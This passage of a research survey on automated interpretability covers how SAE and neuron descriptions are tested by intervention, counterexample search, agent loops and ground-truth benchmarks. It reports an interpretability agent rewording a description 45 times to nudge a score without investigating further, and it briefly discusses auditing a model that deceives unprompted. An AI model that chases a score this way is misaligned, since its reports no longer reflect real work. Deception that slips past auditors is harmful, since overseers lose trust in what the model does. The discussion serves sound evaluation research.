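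In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the right answer. Guo and colleagues chose the example after their main analysis, and it doesn't show how common such cases are. The gradient also usually became inaccurate when they steered with five times a feature's highest observed activation.

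### An intervention that succeeds for the wrong reason

These results support testing descriptions by intervention, but a successful intervention doesn't prove a description correct either. Ronge and colleagues note that researchers have taken successful steering as an important sign that a feature's interpretation is correct. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this inference can fail.

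Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three activations, $(x,0,x)$, and computes its output as $2h_2+h_3$. The first activation varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could change the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third activation alone determines the output.

Now run the network on 1, and swap in values from a run on 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 means changing only the part of the activations that lies along it:

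$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{h}+\big(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}'-\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}\big)\,\mathbf{v}$$

| Direction swapped | New activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First activation only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second activation only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third activation only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second combined, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The combined direction passes the test perfectly, although neither of its parts does anything alone. The disconnected part supplies the difference between the inputs, and the swap carries that difference into the dormant part, which changes the output. The third activation, which normally carries the number, stays at 1. A researcher who concluded that the network stores its input in the combined direction would be describing a route that the network never uses on its own.

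Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John hand something over, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier work suggested that the model relies on the order of the first two names and that the neurons in layer 8 contribute little. The researchers still searched those neurons for a direction that would make the model favor the wrong name when they replaced the value along it with the value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. They measured how much each swap narrowed the gap between the two names' scores, with 100% meaning no gap on average.

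| Direction or part swapped | Gap closed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found among the layer 8 neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All layer 8 neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of the first direction eliminated most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. This comparison is the main check that Makelov and colleagues recommend. They suggest that the same mechanism explains why editing a model's weights can change a fact even when the edited weights don't store it.

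Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as genuine facts about the network, and they consider a method that changes only 4.2% of answers to have found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that closes half the gap is still important.

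Wu and colleagues also show that the check can reject the right direction. When they removed the disconnected part of the third activation's direction in the small network, the swap kept only 20% of its effect. That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. By the same calculation, the combined direction, which is the wrong one, keeps 40%. If both are rescaled to length 1, both swaps give the full output of 5. Either way, the check can't show which direction is right in this network, because the output depends on a single combination of activations. GPT-2's layers pass on hundreds of combinations, so the check can be more informative there.

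Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that would change the output, which SAE training doesn't do. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an SAE feature could still read a disconnected signal and write to a dormant one, though they don't claim this is typical. The danger for an auditor is a "deception" feature that fires on deceit and produces lies when amplified, but isn't involved when the model deceives someone unprompted.

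The SAE itself can also distort an intervention. Its reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing the model's activations with it may change the output before anyone edits a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this by adding only the intended change to the original activations:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{h}+D(\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}}-\mathbf{z})$$

Here **z** holds the feature activations and *D* the decoder directions. If nobody changes a feature, the model's activations stay exactly as they were.

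### Features that the network uses but can do without

The opposite error is to dismiss a feature because removing it changes nothing. Suppose two features, *a* and *b*, both equal 1, and the output is min(1, *a* + *b*). Removing either feature leaves the output at 1, and only removing both lowers it to 0. Small changes to either feature also have no effect, so the gradient is zero and the measure used by Guo and colleagues would also miss them. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that, in real networks, some later components are normally inactive and take over when an earlier one is removed.

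Redundancy may partly explain why swapping a single neuron in GPT-2 XL never changed the answer as expected. It could also affect SAE features, because a large dictionary may split one concept among several of them. Removing groups of features together would reveal some of these cases, but the number of groups grows quickly. If 300 features are active on a token, there are 44,850 pairs to try. Descriptions could narrow the search by suggesting which features have similar effects, if they describe what the features do as well as when they fire.

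## Searching for counterexamples and revising the explanation

A unit's activation can be measured on any new sentence, so an explainer can treat its description as a hypothesis and search for counterexamples. Bills and colleagues did this in 2023 by having GPT-4 write sentences that fit an existing description, recording the neuron's activations on them, and asking GPT-4 to revise the description accordingly. The revisions raised the scores. EleutherAI's Delphi skips the testing and revision and writes each description in one attempt. Newer systems restore them with agents, which are language models that run experiments and react to the results over many rounds.

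### The loop on one feature

The procedure has five steps:

1. List several descriptions that fit the passages on which the unit fired.
2. Write or find inputs on which these rivals make different predictions.
3. Run the inputs through the model and record the unit's activation.
4. Drop or revise the descriptions that failed, add new rivals, and return to step 2 until new inputs stop changing the answer.
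5. Test the surviving description on inputs that played no part in the search.

Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that could easily be mistaken for a "video" feature. Their agent tested that explanation with sentences about music videos and concluded that the feature responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general.

Music videos can rule out "video", but they leave other descriptions standing. The next table shows what four rivals predict for four invented sentences:

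| Sentence | video | recorded evidence | video evidence | evidence of a crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The band released a new music video. | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| A wiretap caught him planning the theft. | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| A neighbor saw him take the money. | silent | silent | silent | fires |
| Security video showed him taking the money. | fires | fires | fires | fires |

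No two columns are the same, so the four results would match one rival, or none if the list lacks the right description. The last sentence can't distinguish between the rivals, but it is a useful control. If the feature doesn't activate on it either, the sentences may be too short or too unusual to activate the feature.

Bayes' rule shows how much the choice of sentence matters. For rivals *A* and *B* and a result *y*,

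$$\frac{P(A\mid y)}{P(B\mid y)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(y\mid A)}{P(y\mid B)}$$

Suppose the description "video" starts out ten times as likely as "recorded evidence", because the word appears in nearly every example, and each description has a 10% chance of being wrong about any one sentence. If the feature doesn't fire on a sentence about a music video, that result has a probability of 0.1 under "video" and 0.9 under "recorded evidence". One such result cuts the odds in favor of "video" from 10 to about 1.1, and a second makes "recorded evidence" about eight times as likely as "video". Testing a hundred sentences about security videos would leave the odds at 10, because both descriptions predict that the feature will fire on them. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so it doesn't hold for two nearly identical sentences about music videos.

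The final step needs its own sample because a search for counterexamples deliberately collects unusual inputs, and a description's error rate on those doesn't show how often it is wrong in ordinary text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has a good design for this step. It draws the explainer's examples and the test passages from separate sets of articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each. Each test uses up to 50 passages on which the feature fires, 50 random passages on which it doesn't fire, and up to 50 on which it doesn't fire but a feature with a similar direction does. Two language models write descriptions and each tests the other's, so neither judges its own wording.

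### Finding text that breaks a description

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for counterexamples in existing text by searching for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that these counterexamples refute descriptions more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They also split each description into components, which suits features with several triggers, and explore a tree of alternative revisions so that one bad revision doesn't end the search.

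A language model can write counterexamples that a corpus may not contain. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used one to construct counterexamples to "reasoning" labels, including texts without reasoning that activated a feature and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. Such labels are therefore both too narrow and too broad. In a small steering study, changing these features' activations also had little effect on benchmark performance.

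A model that writes tests may miss the same patterns as the model that wrote the description. Parkhamchuk and Payne found a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u", although its automatic description was about short substrings. A test-writing model that overlooks final letters is unlikely to produce two words that differ only in their final letter. Similar passages from a corpus might include such a pair by accident, so it helps to use both model-written tests and corpus passages.

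Written tests are easiest to interpret in pairs that differ in one detail, such as "the robbery video" and "the wedding video". If the feature fires on "video" only in the first phrase, the word before it must be the cause. The differing word has to come before "video" if the model processes text from left to right. In such a model, "the video of the robbery" and "the video of the wedding" always give the same activation on "video", because the difference comes later.

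*SAEExplainer* uses the feedback earlier, by training the explainer to prefer descriptions that better match the feature's activations. Its description of the Dart feature names the language and objects in it such as "package:flutter", which belongs to a toolkit for building apps. Text written from this description activated the feature strongly, unlike text written from Neuronpedia's label. This is a clear improvement, but a feature that responds only to the toolkit would pass the same test. Testing Dart code that doesn't use the toolkit would show whether the feature responds to the language more generally.

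### Agents that run the loop

*SAGE* (2025) has an agent run the whole loop, testing and refining several explanations of a feature over many rounds. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) does the same for features that are hard to interpret, and reports 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than current methods. One feature had seemed opaque to the researchers, but an agent explained it as responding to tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. The paper concludes that some features look uninterpretable only because explainers get a single attempt.

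The gain was measured on difficult features, where a first description leaves the most room for improvement, and may not generalize to ordinary ones. Selection can also exaggerate it. If researchers pick features because their first descriptions scored badly on a noisy test, a second attempt will tend to score higher even if it uses no new information. For a fair comparison, the one-shot method should therefore get a second attempt as well.

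*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system called InterpAgent. For each candidate description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. It then ranks the candidates on seven metrics, including detection, a language model's overall judgment, and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts, and selects the candidate with the best average rank. The agent inspects the metrics with the weakest results and proposes new descriptions. If two quite different descriptions do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

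Even a perfect result on 12 texts leaves much room for error. If the description fails on a share *q* of the texts it covers, 12 texts chosen at random from that set will all activate the feature with probability (1 − *q*)¹², which is still 5% when *q* is 0.22.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote a one-shot label and then revised it up to four times:

| Explainer | Features | One-shot label ranked first | Some revision ranked first | Average per revision |
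|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% | 19.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 20.8% |

The win rates don't support Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's conclusion that revision consistently beats one-shot labels. Four revisions and one label make five candidates, so each would win 20% of the time if revision made no difference. With Gemini, the one-shot label won almost exactly 20% of the time. With Claude, it won 16.7% of the time, but this comes from only 60 features and is compatible with 20%. With GPT-4o mini, it won more than twice as often as the average revision. Each round also didn't clearly improve on the one before, since Gemini's first revision won more often than any later one. A fairer comparison would have the one-shot method write five descriptions without feedback and use the same metrics to choose among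 them.

Individual cases are more persuasive. One feature had a label about expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly in technology and troubleshooting. Text written from this label activated the feature no more than control texts did. All four revisions changed the label to informal French. Text written from the best revision activated the feature 2.5 standard deviations more than control texts did. The detection test barely distinguished the wrong label from the right ones. It used only five activating and five non-activating passages, so the difference between the old label's F1 of 0.89 and the revisions' 1.00 corresponds to a single missed passage.

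The same case shows how unreliable a small batch of tests can be. Another revision had almost the same wording as the best one, but its texts activated the feature less than its controls did, by 0.7 standard deviations. All the revisions kept the original label's subject, technology. Since no candidate was simply "informal French", the ranking couldn't show whether the feature also fires on a French recipe. An explainer that revises a wrong description can keep part of the mistake, so the candidates should include some that drop each condition in turn.

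The loop cost about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, roughly 30 times as much as a one-shot label. Running it on a dictionary of 34 million features would cost about $200,000. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4, which would bring the total to about $4 million. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At these prices, researchers might reserve the loop for features on which an important conclusion depends.

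### An agent that did no better than one attempt

Parkhamchuk and Payne began by checking Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They wanted each description to be short, account for most of the feature's activations, hold up under attempts to disprove it, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 descriptions (38%) failed these criteria. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was better explained by the next token it predicts. Two were false, and three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words to list days and times.

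With only 50 features, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. The measured rate also depends on strict criteria. Only nine descriptions (18%) failed because they were wrong about when the feature fires.

The researchers built an agent to correct these failures. It could look at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, write texts to test a description, amplify a feature to see its effect on the output, and check its own score. Delphi described one feature as being about the preposition "on", whereas the agent correctly identified nouns related to television. For a broader comparison, interpretability experts also wrote descriptions with Neuronpedia's tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the automatic descriptions and the evaluations.

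| Source of the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one attempt | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The comparison covers 27 features. The embedding score uses a text-embedding model to measure how closely a description resembles the passages on which the feature fires. Delphi and the agent each won 13 times, so the difference of about two points between them is no evidence that either is better. The experts could test their ideas in the same ways as the agent, but their average was 16 points below Delphi's.

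Part of the agent's problem was the score it was trying to raise. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then made 45 attempts at rewording the description, gaining about 2% without investigating the feature further. Such a gain can come from chance alone. If 45 equally good wordings each had an independent random error of one point, the best would exceed the average by about 2.2 points. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

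The agent also rarely amplified features, because knowing their effects didn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. An expert's description of one feature, that it predicts a next token related to applications, scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. A loop that revises descriptions to raise scores like these will tend to reproduce the errors they miss, however good its experiments are.

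### Whether the scorer or the features set the limit

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest two possible explanations for these results. The scorer may penalize careful descriptions because it handles their qualifications poorly, or many features may have no clean description, which would limit how well any method could perform. They call their results weak evidence for the second explanation.

One case strongly supports the first reading. Delphi described a feature as "The phrase 'so far'", and this description scored 97.5% on detection. An expert described the same feature as firing on "so" in "so far", "thus" in "thus far" and "to" in "to date", and that description scored 59%. The longer description covers every passage that the shorter one covers. If a scorer applied both correctly, the longer one could lose points only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" but don't activate the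 feature. For balanced accuracy to fall from 97.5% to 59%, about 77% of the passages that don't activate the feature would have to contain one of these phrases, which is far too many for random text. Nearly all of the difference must therefore come from how the scorer applied the description.

Other results support this interpretation. One expert description scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although it had seemed accurate when tested by hand. A feature with no describable pattern should pull scores toward the 50% expected from guessing, but these scores are far below that. The experts' descriptions also lost only 1.6 points on the embedding score, which doesn't require a language model to apply the description's conditions.

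The evidence for a ceiling comes from sorting the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token:

| Token concentration | Features | Best method for each feature | Delphi | Agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
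| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

Even the best scores are about 15 points lower for features that spread over many tokens. Delphi's and the agent's scores were also correlated across features (0.81). A ceiling would produce this pattern, but the lower scores could also come from the scorer, which can apply "the word 'forever'" more easily than a description of an abstract pattern. The samples are also small, with only five features in each of three of the four groups.

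A ceiling also can't explain the experts' results. The automatic methods reached about 90% on the most concentrated features, so the experts could have scored well above 70%. Their low scores are better explained by the scorer, or by real faults in their descriptions that nobody measured independently. A ceiling may still explain why the agent didn't beat Delphi. Some features do seem to have faults that no wording can fix. Tian and colleagues found features that failed to fire on texts much like the features' own examples.

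Researchers could compare many descriptions without using a language model as the scorer. A program can find every "so far", "thus far" and "to date" in a large corpus and count how often the feature fires on each, which would give the precision and recall of both descriptions. If the feature fires on all three phrases, the expert's description is better, whatever score a language model gives it. If the feature rarely fires on "to date", the shorter description may be better. The study covers only one layer of one model, and Haiku both wrote and scored the automatic descriptions, so it may have favored its own style.

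### Testing descriptions of neurons in three ways

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the November 2026 companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues had agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. They then gave the descriptions to a judge model and tested them in three ways:

| Test | Result | An error it should expose | An error it can miss |
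|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | The description names the wrong subject | It covers rare cases on which the neuron is silent |
| Simulate the neuron's activations and put them into the model | 73% of the restorable damage recovered | It gives the wrong tokens or strengths where the neuron fires strongly | It is wrong where the neuron is weak or silent |
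| Write text from the description | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of text | It doesn't lead to the trigger | It also covers other things, or omits a second trigger |

The 95% figure comes from a test on random text, not near misses, so it has the same weakness as other tests with random negatives. For a neuron that fires only on "don't stop", the description "the word 'stop'" would do just as well as the exact description. The accuracy shows that the descriptions are highly informative about the neurons, but not that they state exactly when the neurons fire.

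The simulation test is more demanding because it measures how much a description's errors harm the model's predictions. The researchers switch off a neuron, which increases the model's prediction error, and then replace its activations with those the judge predicted from the description. If switching it off adds ten units of error and at most eight can be removed, a result of 73% means that the simulation removed about 5.8. Errors count for more on tokens where the neuron matters more. The result applies to strong activations, which account for most of the neurons' influence according to the same study. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a description wrongly extends to text on which the neuron does not activate.

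Writing text that activates a feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens would be hard to do from an unrelated description. But one very strong example is enough to succeed, so a label as broad as "belt" could pass after enough attempts. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* shows that strong activations don't require a description. Its text generator receives only a feature's direction, but for most SAE features it reached activations comparable to the strongest in a smaller corpus of ten million tokens. It failed to activate 11% of the features at all. A useful control would be to have the same writer also work from a similar but competing description of each feature. If text written from "the word 'stop'" and from "'stop' after 'don't'" reached equally high activations, the test couldn't distinguish between the two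 descriptions.

The choice of text matters for all three tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the results are based on, since interpretability is most useful for anticipating what a model will do in new situations. They propose testing the descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that holds on ordinary web text could fail on any of these, and an auditor would care particularly about malicious prompts.

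Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons. A neuron can't fire on a token that never reaches it, so a description may fit only because the router has already removed the exceptions. In two other models of this kind, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, which suggests that much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router depends much less on which token it receives. A description of such a neuron should at least state whether it covers all text or only the tokens that the router sends to the neuron.

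## Tests on units whose true description is known

Nobody knows the exact description of a real SAE feature, so a high score can only suggest that a description is right. Kim and colleagues therefore call such scores "surrogate signals". To get around this problem, researchers build a unit that follows a rule they chose, hide the rule from the explainer, and compare the explainer's description with the rule. They can then count near misses directly.

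### Functions built to a known rule

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of this kind, with 2,275 small functions. OpenAI's 2023 paper had used only 19 such puzzles. Of the FIND functions, 1,000 transform numbers, 1,000 transform strings of letters and 275 respond to words. Some add random noise, some combine two rules, and some depart from their rule on a small part of the inputs.

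The functions most like neurons respond to a subject, such as road transport, or to either of two subjects. An open language model, Vicuna-13B, judges whether an input word is related to the subject by answering 1 or 0. The function returns

$$s=\frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are Vicuna's probabilities for the two answers. There are 200 of these functions. The other 75 word functions map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital.

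The explainer can't see the rule. In one setup, it gets ten words with their outputs, two of them related to the subject, and writes a description. In another, it works as an agent that chooses its own inputs and runs the function on them. A third setup combines the two. GPT-4 did best of the four language models in the study:

| Functions | Test | Agent alone | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
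| Numbers | Code matches the outputs | 0.33 | | |
| Strings | Code matches the outputs | 0.23 | | |
| Strings | Multiple choice | 0.82 | | |
| Subjects | Multiple choice | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | Multiple choice | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

In the multiple-choice test, a judge model reads the description and picks which of three examples belongs to the function, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Current models would probably do better than those tested in 2023.

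The agent's results on string functions depended heavily on the test. Its code reproduced the outputs for only 23% of the functions, but its verbal descriptions scored 0.82 on the multiple-choice test. Writing code is a separate skill, which may explain part of the gap. The multiple-choice test is also easier, because the wrong answers come from other functions and a roughly correct description is enough to rule them out.

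For the subject functions, a few good examples helped the agent more than experiments did. When it had to find its own inputs, it tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function for arachnids. Once it had two related words, further experiments didn't raise its score.

### Near misses with a known answer

The function for road transport returned 0.98 for "car" and "bus", 0.13 for "train", and almost zero for "boat" and "airplane". GPT-4 described it as selective for ground transportation vehicles. This is too broad, because trains also travel on the ground. GPT-4 had tested "train" before it wrote the description, so it already had the counterexample.

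Rules with exceptions produced near misses most consistently. FIND includes 50 such rules among its relations, such as a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The prompt included a warning that the rule might fail for some inputs and an instruction to describe them. The explainer still missed the exception in almost all cases, and its descriptions of these functions were much like those of functions without exceptions.

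Schwettmann and colleagues think the likely cause is limited sampling. About 12 of the world's 195 countries are in South America, so ten countries drawn at random would miss all of them 52% of the time. Trying one country from each continent would almost always find the exception with fewer tests.

The scores barely reflected these errors. Only two of the ten questions about each function concerned the exception. A judge who knows only the general rule gets the other eight right and can guess the remaining two, for an average score of 0.87. Functions with an exception even scored slightly higher than those without one. GPT-4 was no stricter when asked to compare the description with the true rule. It judged "road transportation" and "transportation" to describe the same function.

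The test for numeric functions has a similar weakness. It accepts the explainer's code $g$ as a match for the true function $f$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^2\big]}<0.1$$

over the range from −128 to 128. Suppose that $f(x)$ is the absolute value of $x$, except between 0 and 10, where it is 64. The description "absolute value" has an error of 0.024 and passes. A similar error occurred with a real FIND function that drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around $x=5.7$. GPT-4 placed the drop between −6 and 0, although it had measured 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7. By this formula the error of its code is about 0.04, low enough to pass.

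The answer key can also be inexact, because it records what the researchers prompted Vicuna to do, which may differ from what Vicuna does. On average, the subject functions returned 0.85 for words that people had associated with their subjects, but the "hiking" function returned only 0.38. The explanation "hiking" would therefore match the key but predict the function's output poorly.

### Descriptions turned into pictures

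*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests descriptions of neurons in image models. An image generator draws pictures from the description, and the researchers run both these pictures and ordinary control images through the network. One of the test's two scores is the AUC, here the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more than the control image does.

The researchers validated the method on final-layer neurons, whose correct descriptions are the names of their classes. In four image classifiers, the correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random names had average AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49. The method therefore distinguishes correct descriptions from unrelated ones, but the researchers didn't compare correct descriptions with nearly correct ones.

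CoSy should be much better at detecting descriptions that are too broad than ones that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron fires only on dogs but its description is "animal". If a fifth of the generated pictures show dogs and the rest are no different from the controls, the AUC is about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which reveals the error. Now suppose the neuron fires on dogs and cats but its description is "dog". Every generated picture activates it and few control images do, so the AUC is close to 1 and the test misses the error.

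A description can also score low because the generator draws it badly. When Kopf and colleagues compared explanation methods on 50 hidden neurons of ResNet-50, two methods had AUCs of 0.95 and 0.96, while a third, MILAN, had 0.44. MILAN often wrote descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to draw. Some of these might be true of their neurons and still score low. Scores were also lower for neurons in early layers, which tend to respond to simple visual patterns that are hard to put into words.

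*LINE* (2026), a newer method for explaining neurons in vision models, uses CoSy for evaluation. LINE also generates images while searching for a description, so any oddities in generated images could affect both the search and the evaluation.

### Networks built to run a known program

FIND's functions have no internal parts to inspect. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to build a network whose true explanation is known. Researchers can compile a simple program into the network's weights, or train an ordinary network in a way that forces it to follow a chosen explanation. InterpBench, a set of networks, combines the two methods. Its makers compile a program into a transformer, then train a second, more natural one to match it. Training rewards the second network when swapping the activation of one of its parts has the effect the program predicts, and penalizes contributions from parts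 the program doesn't use.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested current models on 84 of these networks. Each network has a circuit, a set of parts that together perform a task, such as computing what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The parts are either whole MLP layers or attention heads, which direct how tokens collect information from earlier ones. An agent observes a part, forms a hypothesis, tests it by intervention and repeats this up to three times. It then gives the part one of five role tags and describes what the part does. Two judge models score the description against the program, and the lower score counts.

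The tags were right for up to 79% of the 163 parts, but answering "mapper" every time would be right for 44%. Description quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was never above 0.59. A half-right description scores 0.5, typically because it names the part's main role but adds a false claim about how the part works, so many of the incorrect descriptions were probably close to correct.

In one case, a part of the model detects individual words from a list of spam keywords, but the agent hypothesized that it combines information from earlier tokens to detect spam patterns tied to particular positions. To test this, the agent planned to change the part's activations on spam words and see whether the model did worse. The model should also do worse if the part only detects individual words, so the experiment can't refute the false claim about positions and earlier tokens. A useful test would have changed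 the earlier words and left the spam word in place.

The agents had different weaknesses. On a sample of 17 parts, human raters scored GPT-5.4's planned tests highest (1.71 out of 2), but only 52% of its code ran without error across the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower for its plans (1.24), but its code worked 93% of the time. Some of these failures reflect programming ability more than skill at interpretation, and Khan and colleagues expect better tools to reduce them.

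Building such networks is difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to extend InterpBench with 30 more programs. For 21 of them, the trained network didn't reproduce the program's behavior on new inputs, and another program took too long to compile, which left eight.

Planted features are a simpler way to test SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations by adding up known directions, with realistic complications such as features that tend to occur together. They can then check whether an SAE finds those directions and fires at the right times. One type of SAE improved its reconstructions without learning the true features. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that these planted features have no meaning in natural language, so researchers can't use them to test automatic descriptions.

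### Published findings as the answer key

Researchers have worked out some circuits in real language models by hand, and their descriptions can be compared with an explainer's. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for six circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. One of the circuits completes sentences in which John hands something to Mary, the task Makelov and colleagues had used to test their directions. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 examined each part of a circuit, making about 14 tool calls per part. For comparison, a one-shot system wrote its descriptions in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results.

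Both systems came fairly close to the published descriptions, and the agent did no better overall than the one-shot system. Earlier agents that experimented on SAE features also did no better than a single attempt. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and revise its ideas an advantage that comparing final answers can't measure. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't show that the agent's extra work made its descriptions more accurate.

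The comparison was also lenient. A judge model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of only two to seven published descriptions for that circuit, so a slightly inaccurate description would usually still be closer to the right one than to the others.

The reference labels also contained errors. An earlier study had labeled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages from the Pile, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The published label was therefore not quite right, or at least true only of a narrower range of text than its wording suggests, and an explainer that described the head correctly would have scored lower for it.

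Automatic labels can be poor references for judging new explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) evaluated a trained explainer against existing automatic labels of features. The researchers examined the explainer's apparent errors and attributed 43.5% to poor reference labels and 11% to the judge. Another 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer, and most of the rest involved features that fire too rarely to provide enough examples.

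An explainer may also have learned the published answer during training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the John and Mary circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their roles. Such recall was easy to miss in its ordinary analysis, because it didn't mention recognizing the task, its answers weren't perfect, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper. But one description from the one-shot system used the paper's term "name mover". Given only the task for another circuit, Claude could guess a mechanism much like the published one.

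To find out how much memory contributed, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled versions of them. If Claude had relied only on memory, scrambling should have made little difference. Performance held up until the scrambled share exceeded about 70%, then fell substantially for both systems, so memory can't explain all of it. When the evidence was only partly scrambled, memory may have helped, but the systems could also have recovered the pattern from the unscrambled results.

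Khan and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out the John and Mary task and using less widely discussed programs. But a correct answer on their benchmark can still come from guessing. They gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, which identified the overall task as often as their own system did. Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

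### Swapping parts that are said to do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, then giving one head the weights of the other should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head looks separately from those that determine what it passes on. After each swap, they measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when nothing has changed. The distance between two heads is

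$$d(h_1,h_2)=\frac12\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{look}}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{pass}}}\Big)$$

The systems sort the heads into groups with the same supposed function. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is positive when a head is closer to its own group. For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.3 give a score of 0.33. Averages for five of the six tasks were:

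| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| John and Mary, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
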